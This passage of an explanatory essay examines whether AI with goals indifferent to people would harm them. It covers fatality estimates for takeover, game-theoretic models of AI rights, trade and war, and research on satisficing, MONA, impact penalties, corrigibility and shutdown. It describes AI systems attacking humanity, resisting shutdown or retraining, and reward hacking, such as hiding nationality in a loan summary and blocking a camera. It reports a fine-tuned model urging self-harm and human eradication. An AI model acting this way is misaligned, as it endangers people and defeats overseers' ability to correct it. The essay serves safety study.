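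Yudkowsky and Soares show many ways that slight concern could fail, but a long list doesn't establish how likely failure is. Counting possible goals has the same problem, as discussed in the previous section. A system that checked whether people objected to its plans would avoid several of the outcomes on the list. But Christiano's argument about resources shows only that very little of this kind of concern would be needed, not that a system would have it.

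### Estimates of deaths in an AI takeover

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned systems took control of effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average, with a 25% chance that everyone would. He counts it as death if a system changes someone beyond recognition without their consent. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

He starts with an 85% chance that the system has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because someone else would reward it. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that the system has such a motive and that it is enough. After allowing for stronger motives, he puts the chance of extinction through industrial growth at 15%. The rest of the risk comes from deaths during the takeover itself and from systems that actively want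 people dead.

Greenblatt later became more pessimistic. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he gave a 35% chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of all people, or do something comparably bad to them. He also thought it only 35% likely that a system would use more than a ten-billionth of its resources to keep people alive out of its own concern for them. Much of his remaining optimism depended on the possibility that others, such as distant civilisations, would reward the system for sparing people.

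John Clark Levin, who responded to Greenblatt in 2026, expects about 89% of people to die if there is a takeover. He thinks intermediate death tolls are unlikely because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and either they would win early or the system would set out to exterminate them. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the passengers.

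Christiano's estimate is closer to Greenblatt's. He gives about a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, but he thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause than several others. Systems at war with one another might seize resources from people to avoid losing. A weaker system might kill people because it had no other way to control them. Systems might also have particular plans for Earth, or dislike people.

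These figures are personal judgements, and no existing data could test them. They do suggest that showing that a system is slightly kind would remove only part of the danger, because slight kindness would have little effect in a desperate fight for control.

### Survival without control

People might also survive a takeover but never regain control of their future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats this as a likely result of the present course of AI development. A mature superintelligence would have no practical use for people, so it would have no reason to mistreat them the way farmers mistreat animals to get cheap meat. If it cared about them even slightly, it could give them excellent lives using a small amount of matter and energy. The essay suggests that training on human writing might produce this much concern, comparable to most people's reluctance to let a harmless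 civilisation of octopuses die out when saving it would require almost no sacrifice.

People in this scenario could live comfortably for a very long time, but the budget would permanently limit how far they or their descendants could develop. One reader considers the outcome fragile, because people would die out if the system valued them slightly less, and it would share real power with them if it valued them slightly more. The essay's reply to another reader concedes that a stingy enough system could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

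Whether such a system is non-interfering depends on the baseline. Compared with life today, people might be no worse off, and many would be healthier and richer. Compared with a future in which they could have settled those galaxies themselves, they would have lost almost everything. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of confinement a terrarium, and they think that even a terrarium with happy people in it is an unlikely outcome. (A later section considers how bad such futures would be.)

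### Exactly zero concern

Soares says his essay defends only the conditional claim that if a system is utterly indifferent to people, it kills them. Christiano mainly objects that this leaves out the crucial question of whether the system would be utterly indifferent. The two positions are compatible. Under the assumptions of this section, people have no protection from a system with zero concern for them, but a tiny concern of the right kind might be enough to protect them.

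Christiano points out that when so few resources are at stake, a slight preference for or against human survival matters more than the resources do. A system that very slightly preferred a world without people would therefore have a stronger reason to kill them than the sunlight provides.

Strict indifference to people is quite natural for a system with one simple goal. If the goal makes no reference to people, as with the paperclip maximizer, the system's concern for them is exactly zero. If that concern could instead take any value on a continuous scale, it would almost never be zero.

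Indifference to people is less natural for a system with many overlapping preferences. Christiano expects most minds to be like this, and says he knows of no concrete example of an intelligent system that would reliably not care. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI systems would pick up preferences from everything they encounter, as people seem to, and they mostly expect any slight concern to disappear once a system reflects on its goals and modifies itself. The disagreement therefore depends on what training produces and whether it lasts, and very little on the size of the Sun.

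## Can people and systems with different goals live together by trade and law?

People who can't resist a powerful system and have nothing to sell it depend entirely on its goodwill. If they can do it some harm in a fight and some good in peacetime, the system may have reason to leave them alone even if it gives no weight to their interests.

### A hired paperclip maximizer

A system can try to do what its operator wants because it shares her values or because she pays it. Suppose a company hires a paperclip maximizer to keep its accounts. The system does the work well because its wages buy paperclips, and both sides gain. By the 2018 definition, the system is aligned with the company while it works, although its final goal is unrelated to the company's.

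Some writers conclude that people may not need machines that share their values so long as property and contracts hold, and they give several reasons why these might. An attempt to take over the world could fail, and each extra ally makes a leak more likely. A very capable system could earn high wages and buy what it wants. Systems would need predictable laws to make long-term plans. Each system would also eventually become obsolete, so it would have a reason not to make it normal to rob the obsolete. People could then live off their capital, much as pensioners now live off savings they couldn't defend by force.

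The last two reasons are weaker than they look, because the systems could uphold property law among themselves without extending it to people. European settlers in America enforced contracts with one another while taking land from Native Americans. The argument also assumes that an AI system can own its wages, which current law does not allow.

### Why each side might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from the fact that an AI system is its owner's property. The owner may change or delete it, and courts and police would back the owner. A system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40% is worth less to the owner than a replacement that overlaps by 80%, so the owner has a strong reason to replace it. A system that can foresee this has a reason to resist. The owner benefits from the shutdown, but everyone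 bears the risk that the system retaliates.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs. The AIs have moderate power, meaning that people can't reliably control them, but the AIs can't be sure of defeating humanity. Each side can attack or ignore the other. Human attacks include shutting down or retraining AIs, and an AI attack is anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Both sides aim for permanent victory, because a surviving rival could strike back.

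| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans ignore them, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the humans. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for the humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone.

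Only the order of the payoffs matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner can use the resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of them, and that striking first is better than defending. They accept that other games are possible. For example, if a successful surprise attack brought only 2,500, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, and peace could hold without any change in the law.

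### Why protection from shutdown is not enough

Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect people to destroy them if possible. Giving them a right not to be deleted is more promising. Their owners could still make them work nearly all the time, but would have to treat them a little better. Salib and Goldstein suppose that, with this right, obedient AIs get a payoff of 1,500 and the humans who exploit them get 3,500. The AIs prefer this to war, which would get them 1,000, and the humans prefer it to leaving the AIs alone, which would get them 3,000.

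Oddly, this peace could break down if people became kinder. If they stopped exploiting the AIs, the AIs would get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by not attacking. The peace also depends heavily on the starting numbers. The AIs must get more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work, although the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

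The promise is also not very believable. Anything the AIs gain from the right is something people could otherwise have extracted from them, so the AIs have reason to expect people to repeal the right once keeping it means giving up a lot.

### Many small contracts

Unlike such a right, a contract benefits both parties. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 3 if they trade and 1 if they don't. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing. The seller can cheat in the same way, so neither trades. If a court would make the cheat pay damages and costs, cheating brings only 2, and both do better to keep the contract.

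Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and AIs make ordinary deals with each other. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A contract not to attack each other wouldn't work, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it, and perhaps nobody to sue. To make ordinary deals, the AI would need the right to make contracts, the right to own property so that others couldn't take its earnings, and the right to sue for damage so that people couldn't extort its work by threatening to destroy it. Corporations already have all these rights. The proposal requires AI systems to respond to incentives, but not to be conscious.

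A single deal earns each side 3, far less than the 5,000 prize for attacking. But an attack ends the game, while sides that keep trading will each have earned 5,001 after 1,667 deals. Peace is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual attack, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together.

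How much trust peace needs depends on how much the parties expect to earn from trade. Let T be each side's total earnings from trade and q the probability that the other side keeps the peace. Trading is worth qT on average, and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Trading is therefore better when

q > 1,000 / (T − 4,000).

At 1,667 deals, each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other will keep the peace for peace to be worth choosing. The break-even probability falls to 50% if trade brings 6,000, and to about 17% if it brings 10,000. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from long-term trade to be enormous, which would make peace the safer choice as well as the more profitable one.

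That expectation holds only if the parties are patient. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and remark that including it would generally just mean more deals. But if each deal counts for a fraction δ of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, a party that discounts the future by more than about 20% a year would therefore prefer to attack. The model also fixes the prize at 5,000, although a victor could use what it seized to earn more each year. Finally, the series must have no known end, because a party that knows which deal is the last would lose no future trade by attacking then.

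Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from groups with similar needs and abilities, and we can't safely assume that AI's needs or abilities will be similar to ours.

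### Why rational parties can still fight

If war destroys resources, both sides could do better by agreeing in advance on the division it would produce. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40% from fighting. Both sides gain from any settlement that gives each more than 40%, which leaves a range of 20 percentage points to bargain over. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* explains that such a range exists whatever the odds of winning, as long as war causes losses.

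We then need to explain why anyone fights. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) argues that two standard causes of war are especially likely to lead to war with AI systems that have broadly human abilities.

One obstacle to a settlement is poor information. Suppose each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 × 80% = 56% of the resources from war, and no settlement can give 56% to both. Goldstein thinks such mistakes are likely because people struggle to measure what AI systems can do and to interpret how they work. People and AIs may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. To limit poor information, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a broad right to privacy, which could conceal new abilities.

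The other answer is that the parties can't commit to keeping a deal. Suppose the odds are even today, but in a year the AIs will have a 90% chance of winning. They could then expect 72% from a war and would accept no less, leaving people with at most 28%. If nearly everything at stake comes after that first year, people do better to fight now for an expected 40%. The AIs could promise, perhaps sincerely, not to use their new strength, but nothing would hold them to it later. Historians sometimes explain the First World War this way, as a strong power's attempt to stop a rising one while it still could.

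Better information wouldn't remove this second danger. People might attack because both sides agreed exactly on how fast the AIs were improving.

### Comparative advantage

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to sell. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, they could still have something to sell even if AI systems did every job better. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

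| | Time for 10 hot dogs | Time for 15 buns | Total without trade | Total with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does, but its lead is larger in buns. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia saves an hour and Sylvania saves five. The gains from trade depend on what each country gives up to make each good, and Freedonia gives up a lot of buns for every hour it spends on hot dogs.

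Yudkowsky objects that the calculation assumes Sylvania will go on existing. Suppose Sylvania's fields would save Freedonia three hours, and conquering them would take one. Seizing them would then save two hours, twice as much as trade. He gives the examples of Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land, and horses, which could still do useful work after cars arrived, but not always enough to pay for their hay.

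Comparative advantage implies that some exchange is better for both sides than none, provided both remain free to work. It doesn't imply that the weaker side can earn enough to live on, or that the stronger side has no better option than exchange.

Salib and Goldstein accept part of this. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and does everything better than people. Since it can copy itself, it isn't short of time, and its scarce resource is more likely to be energy or computer chips. If energy is scarce, as with the computing centre at the dam, the AI would do better to take over the power supply and let people starve, because they need energy to live. If chips are scarce, the AI might hire people to maintain its servers, so that it could spend its chip time on prime numbers instead of on controlling robots. In return, it could give them things that take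 little chip time to provide.

In the second case, the AI would pay people no more than the value of the chip time they save it. Better robot software reduces the amount of chip time saved. But Salib and Goldstein argue that each hour of chip time also becomes more valuable as the AI becomes more capable, so human work could become more valuable to it. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which change is faster. Even if chips are scarce, people's land and electricity would still be useful to the AI, because it could use both to build chip factories.

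### What would make a promise believable

An AI that trades with people has to believe that they will keep paying. Today its owner can take whatever it earns, and a government that granted it rights could repeal them or tax its earnings away. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while people could still profit from dominating the systems, because giving up that profit would be more convincing than words. They think an early grant carries little risk, because weak systems would stay controllable and people would probably override the rights after a serious attack. But if people would readily override the rights, granting them is a less convincing promise.

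People in turn have to believe that an AI will not use its earnings to prepare an attack. Once it has property, it has something to lose, so fines and bans can deter it. Salib and Goldstein would forbid it to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight. They would also require it to report how it uses computing power. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped it towards ungovernable power, because early violations might do no visible harm.

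These rules can work only while people can detect violations and collect the fines. An indifferent system keeps a bargain only while doing so serves its goal. A person who shares the other party's interests, or who dislikes cheating, has a reason to keep a promise even when doing so no longer benefits them.

### When the balance shifts

Lasting coexistence through trade and law needs a rough balance of power, agreements that someone can enforce, and gains from trade that exceed the gains from seizure. The dam example shows how the balance of power and the gains from trade depend on each other. When the villagers guarded their power lines, the system's best raid brought it a net gain of 20 units of energy a day. Suppose the villagers also repair the system's machines and would stop after a raid. If the repairs are worth more than 20 units a day to the system, it leaves their supply alone.

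If the system gets better at taking things and uses half as many units to do it, its net gain rises to 40 units, and the villagers are protected only if their repairs are worth more than that to the system. If taking uses no units at all, the repairs have to be worth more than 80. Meanwhile, the system may learn to do the repairs itself, which makes the villagers' work worth less to it.

Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would not restrain a system so strong that it risks nothing by fighting and gains nothing from trade. They add that it would have to be very strong, because even a losing side can destroy things the winner wants. To deter an attack, people could use an off switch that works only some of the time, or a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humanity were about to lose. People could also look for kinds of work that complement what AIs do.

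The main risk of the proposal is that a moderately powerful AI uses its legal earnings to become overwhelmingly powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights such an AI would attack anyway, so at worst rights postpone the conflict, though they concede that the later conflict could be harder for humans to win. Their reply depends on the assumptions of their initial game. If people could have kept control by other means, or if attacking was never the AI's best choice, granting it rights could create a new danger.

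## Can limits on a system's goals keep it harmless?

Trade and law restrain an indifferent system from outside, and they work less well as it grows stronger. Designers could instead limit the form of its motives so that, whatever it wants, it has little reason to take what people need. In the dam example, a system satisfied with 30 units of energy left the villagers 70, although it cared no more about them than the system that took everything. Researchers have proposed goals that can be fully satisfied, goals that cover only the near future, penalties for side effects, and motives based on actions instead of outcomes.

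### Goals that can be satisfied

A system that is satisfied at 30 units of energy still has a reason to make its supply more certain if it maximises expected utility, like Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. With a 99.9% chance of getting 30 units and otherwise nothing, its expected utility is 29.97. Taking a backup supply from the villagers might raise that to 29.997. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to paint one car red. It could always use more energy to build defences against anyone ever painting the car blue.

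A satisficer avoids this problem by choosing any action whose expected utility is at least a fixed threshold, t. If t is 29, a 99.9% chance of 30 units is enough. But the rule also permits drastic actions. The system could meet the threshold by asking the villagers for ten more units, or by writing a second program that maximises digits of pi and takes all 100. Yudkowsky remarks that building a maximiser might be the laziest choice, since the maximiser would do all the work. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the same supplement, adds that laziness wouldn't stop a system from rewriting itself to be less lazy, as long as that was easy.

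Developers could penalise a system in training for doing more than a task needs. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that this would produce only a "surface patch", which would not last as the system reflected and changed itself. They think that pushing towards an outcome is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing only a little and never building anything that pushes harder. They offer no experiment that tests this prediction.

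Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* starts instead from goals that a system already has. If training leaves an AI with an unintended wish for high scores, developers can give it high scores as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. The essay compares such wishes to hunger, which isn't shameful but would lead almost anyone to steal if they had no other way to eat. Developers would look for a guaranteed reward that the AI values as much as, say, a 99% chance of the outcome that would best satisfy its wish. If the AI trusted them to deliver the reward and had no other unintended wishes, it would gain from attempting a takeover only if the attempt was almost sure to succeed.

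The method can backfire if some of the AI's wishes are ambitious, because once the easily satisfied ones are met, the ambitious ones have more influence on what it does. Redwood Research also doubts that the method would contain an AI vastly more powerful than people.

### Short horizons

A system may also leave people alone because the benefits of taking power would come too late to count toward its goal. Suppose a raid on the dam takes a month to prepare, and the system's goal counts only the digits it calculates in the next week. Preparing the raid would reduce that week's digits, and any gain would come after the week ended. This short horizon would no longer protect the villagers if the system learned to take the dam in an hour.

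Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply short horizons to training. Their aim is to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Because ordinary reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, a system can learn to spend several steps setting up a trick. MONA trains it to choose the action a in state s that maximises only

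r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight and not from what happened to work.

The researchers compared the two methods in three small environments. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

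In another environment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as high as is possible without using nationality.

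In the last test, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole on a simulated grid. Agents with long horizons learned to obstruct a camera so that they could push in a second block and collect another reward, but the agent trained with MONA did not.

For MONA to work, the overseer's approval must not depend on the actual consequences of the system's actions. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the hidden use of nationality returned. MONA also can't prevent single-step tricks, and it rules out excellent plans that no overseer would recognise as good. Most importantly for orthogonal goals, it removes one reason training might teach long-term scheming, but the system could still get long-term goals from some other source.

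### Penalties for side effects

An impact penalty lets a system pursue its goal but lowers its score when it changes the rest of the world. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing the world expected if the system is switched on with the world expected if it is not. The comparison covers a very large number of measurements, many of no interest to anyone, in the hope that any major change will affect some of them. However, the penalty also applies to useful changes with an enormous impact, such as a cure for cancer.

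Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), penalises changes in what the system could achieve. Leaving aside a scaling factor, it replaces the reward R(s, a) with

R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Each Qᵢ measures how well the system could pursue an auxiliary goal i after taking action a, or after doing nothing (∅). The weight λ sets how much the difference between the two matters. Because the formula uses absolute values, gaining abilities counts against the system as much as losing them. The auxiliary goals don't have to be human goals, so the penalty can discourage the system from seeking power without needing a description of what people value.

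Suppose the computing centre's system has two auxiliary goals, heating a greenhouse and pumping water. It could score 20 on either with its present supply and 100 with the whole dam. Seizing the dam changes each score by 80, so the penalty is 160λ. If the seizure is worth 80 to the system, any weight λ above 0.5 makes the penalty larger than the gain. A lower weight leaves the seizure worthwhile, while a very high weight may stop the system from doing anything useful.

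The formula also needs a baseline, and every obvious choice has a fault:

- **The starting state.** The system counts changes that other people make, so it may try to stop the villagers from building a new mill.
- **A world in which it never acted.** If the system saves a harvest, it can reduce its penalty by ruining the crop afterwards.
- **Doing nothing at this moment.** This is the baseline in the formula above. If the system has just opened a sluice gate, the coming flood is already part of the baseline, so closing the gate counts as an impact.

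A system might also keep its own abilities the same but build a successor that gathers power. As with the satisficer, the limit has to cover whatever the system creates.

### Motives that judge actions

A system could instead have motives that apply to its own actions. It would check whether an action was a lie or a theft before taking it, and refrain if it was. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes this from trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. A system with the first kind of motive would refuse to lie now even if it predicted that telling the truth would lead it to lie five times later.

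He thinks following instructions should work the same way. The system checks whether an action follows its current instructions, and does not try to maximise how much it follows instructions over its lifetime. It would therefore obey an order to shut down, even though it couldn't obey any orders after that. It could still work towards a distant result if someone told it to, because doing so would be following the instruction.

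Omohundro expected machines to shed inconsistent preferences because inconsistency wastes resources. On that basis, one could object that a system which lies later to avoid lying now is inconsistent. Carlsmith replies that its ranking of actions can be perfectly consistent at any one moment, even if what it cares about changes from one moment to the next. He also thinks this inconsistency may waste too few resources to put much pressure on the system to change.

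### Why strange motives might still be safe

Carlsmith wrote the essay as a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. He summarises the book's argument as follows. Current training methods give AI systems a mix of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards. The world that such a system most wants is worth almost nothing to people. A superintelligence could take over and create that world, so it would.

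Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong long-term goal would be disastrous (a later section examines this claim). But the argument concerns a sovereign AI, a term he takes from Yudkowsky for one that people would trust to shape the whole future without correction. Even a sovereign with perfect values would take control, because control would help it do good. He thinks developers should instead aim for systems that follow instructions safely, which includes not seizing power or resisting shutdown.

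Safe instruction-following mainly requires a system to recognise and reject dangerous actions, which Carlsmith compares to recognising cats in photographs. An image classifier can be quite alien, fooled by slight changes to a picture that would never fool a person, and still identify nearly all the cats it is shown. Drawing the most catlike image possible is harder, because a search for the extreme will find any flaw in the system's concept of a cat. Rejecting dangerous actions is closer to recognising cats than to drawing that image.

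Carlsmith makes the same point with an invented value called "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. A system that valued schmonesty would be dangerous only if it actually faced a situation where the two differed, and if the difference led it to seek power. Two honest people may disagree about strange hypothetical cases without either being likely to cheat. In a talk based on the essay, he says nobody has yet made an argument for the fragility of corrigibility comparable to the argument for the fragility of value.

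This narrows the dispute, because evidence that a system has strange motives is not by itself evidence that it will take over. But a system might get its first real chance to seize power only after training, when mistakes are much more serious than mislabeling an image. It might also have behaved well until then only to mislead its developers. Carlsmith acknowledges both problems and says that strange motives make them harder, because it is harder to predict how a system will act on such motives.

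### Four factors in one decision

In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith identifies four factors that affect whether a system "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways nobody intended:

- **Satisfaction** is how much the system likes its best option that doesn't involve going rogue.
- **Ambition** is how much it values the power it could gain.
- **Inhibition** is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power.
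- **Failure aversion** is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money for a life on the run, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears prison.

Carlsmith gives no formula, but a simple version is that the system goes rogue if

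pA − (1 − p)F − I > S,

where p is its chance of success and the other letters stand for the four factors. Suppose the computing centre's system values its present role at S = 20 and control of the dam at A = 100. Its inhibition is I = 10 and its failure aversion is F = 30. The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

| Change | Value of present role | Value of seizing the dam, p = 50% | Value of seizing the dam, p = 99% |
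|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 25 | 88.7 |
| Satisfaction rises to 35 | 35 | 25 | 88.7 |
| Ambition falls to 60 | 20 | 5 | 49.1 |
| Inhibition rises to 40 | 20 | −5 | 58.7 |
| Failure aversion rises to 60 | 20 | 10 | 88.4 |

Any one of the four changes is enough to keep the system in its role when the odds of success are even, but none is enough when success is almost certain. An inhibition of 80 would still hold it back in that case, but only if every way of taking the dam triggered it. For example, a system that is averse to lying will use an honest way to take the dam if there is one. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem.

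Carlsmith concludes that developers should shape a system's options as well as its motives, much as societies prevent crime by locking doors and by teaching children not to steal. He is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could not easily take over and might help people make later systems safe.

### One open-ended preference among many

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a system's ambition would stay low. A person's need for oxygen is easily satisfied, but a wish to improve the world may never be, and someone who has both can always find a use for more resources. In the same way, if a system's utility is the sum of many parts and just one of them keeps rising with energy, the total keeps rising too. Yudkowsky imagines training that produces a goal with a hundred pieces, of which at least one is probably open-ended. If each piece had an independent 5% chance of being open-ended,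 the chance that at least one was would be 99.4%. (With only three pieces, it would be 14%.)

They also argue that a harmless system wouldn't stop companies from building more AI. Yudkowsky says that if a company's system escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Systems that keep working on a hard problem are more profitable than ones that stop early. Even if one company were content with an easygoing system, its competitors would keep building AI.

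Carlsmith replies that a system need not have many strange motives. Training might produce one that cares only about some odd version of reward. More importantly, an open-ended preference gives the system some reason to take over but doesn't determine what it will do overall. Suppose such a preference makes the dam worth 21 to the computing centre's system, one more than its present role. The system would seize the dam if success were certain and it had no inhibitions. With even odds of success and the original inhibition and failure aversion, the attempt would be worth −14.5. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the system.

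He partly agrees with the commercial argument. Customers will want systems that work hard for results years away, so some systems will need some ambition. But few customers need a system that optimises the entire future of the universe. Customers also want systems to follow instructions, including instructions about what not to do. Systems with only short-term goals could still do useful work, such as monitoring other AIs.

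A system that works hard towards a distant result will look for ways around any rule that gets in its way. If the rule has too little weight, the system will break it when enough is at stake. If the rule has absolute weight, the system may put so much effort into avoiding the slightest chance of a violation that it is of little use. The rule must also keep working as the system's understanding of the world changes, and it must apply to any successors the system builds. A reader of the essay argues that training would only add such rules on top of planning that still aims at results, so the system would treat an operator's order to stop as another obstacle.

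Carlsmith takes these problems seriously. He also considers that obedience may be unnatural for a very intelligent mind, which would always tend to pursue its own ends. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems to reject power when nobody understands their motives. If people have to rely on this, he wants them to move quickly to a better method.

### Accepting shutdown

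Corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues first described it in 2015, requires more than obeying an off switch. In their account, as summarized in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

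The philosopher Elliott Thornley has studied a narrower problem. He wants a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The system shouldn't seek shutdown because a system that turns itself off at once is fairly safe but not very useful, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes.

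Thornley proved that ordinary preferences make this difficult. Suppose a system ranks its options consistently and cares about tampering with the shutdown button only for its effects. If it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will press the button itself.

Exact indifference would avoid both results, but it is hard to maintain. Suppose the computing centre's system is indifferent between running for one day to calculate 10 digits and running for two days to calculate 20. If it prefers more digits, it prefers 11 digits in one day to 10, so a single extra digit breaks the indifference and it must also prefer 11 digits in one day to 20 in two.

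Thornley proposes making the system's preferences incomplete. The system prefers more digits to fewer when two histories have the same length, but has no preference between histories of different lengths, even if a digit is added to one of them. It has a reason not to guard the button if guarding would use up time it could spend on digits, because it would end up with fewer digits for any given length. This reason disappears if guarding takes nothing away from its work.

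Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in simulated grids, where agents collect coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. According to Thorstad, the agents scored close to the maximum on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when an agent is equally likely to run for each available length of time. Usefulness is the share of coins an agent collects out of those it could have collected in the time it ran.

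Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness misses what is lost when an agent chooses a short run. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5 coins. It still scores as perfectly useful, because it collects every coin available in the time it has. A neutral agent gives no weight to the fact that a longer run is often better for the people it serves.

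He also doubts that such strong measures are necessary to prevent a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and a system that cares about people's wishes will have a reason to comply. But a strictly indifferent system could understand the request perfectly and still have no reason to obey it.

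### Neutral goals or weak alignment?

Some of these limits don't refer to people. A system that wants 30 units of energy, considers only the next week or has no preference about how long it runs can be completely indifferent to human welfare, and in that sense its goals are orthogonal. But it can still leave people worse off, depending on its circumstances. At the dam, for example, even the easily satisfied system took 10 units from the villagers.

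Other limits refer to what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as part of a game in which the machine's objective is to satisfy human preferences. A system with that objective is not orthogonal. Carlsmith's instruction-follower might have bizarre underlying motives, but it responds to what its operator asks. He also describes a kind of conscientious objector, which would refuse an abhorrent order but would not resist retraining or shutdown.

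A system that reliably refuses to harm people or resist their correction is doing something people want, so it is weakly aligned even if its final goal is to calculate digits of pi. It doesn't have to share most human values, but it can't be indifferent to everything people want, because it has to refuse to harm them even when harming them would let it calculate more digits.

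## What goals do present AI systems show?

Designers have to know what a system wants before they can limit what it wants. Nobody can find a language model's goals by reading its code, because training only adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well. Researchers have to infer goals from what a model says about itself, which outcomes it prefers when asked, and what it does when given a task. Its statements are the least reliable evidence, since a model can write a convincing speech for a tyrant without wanting power.

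### Hostile talk after narrow training

The most openly hostile statements come from models that researchers have altered. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving it a short round of extra training on a small set of conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code without mentioning the flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

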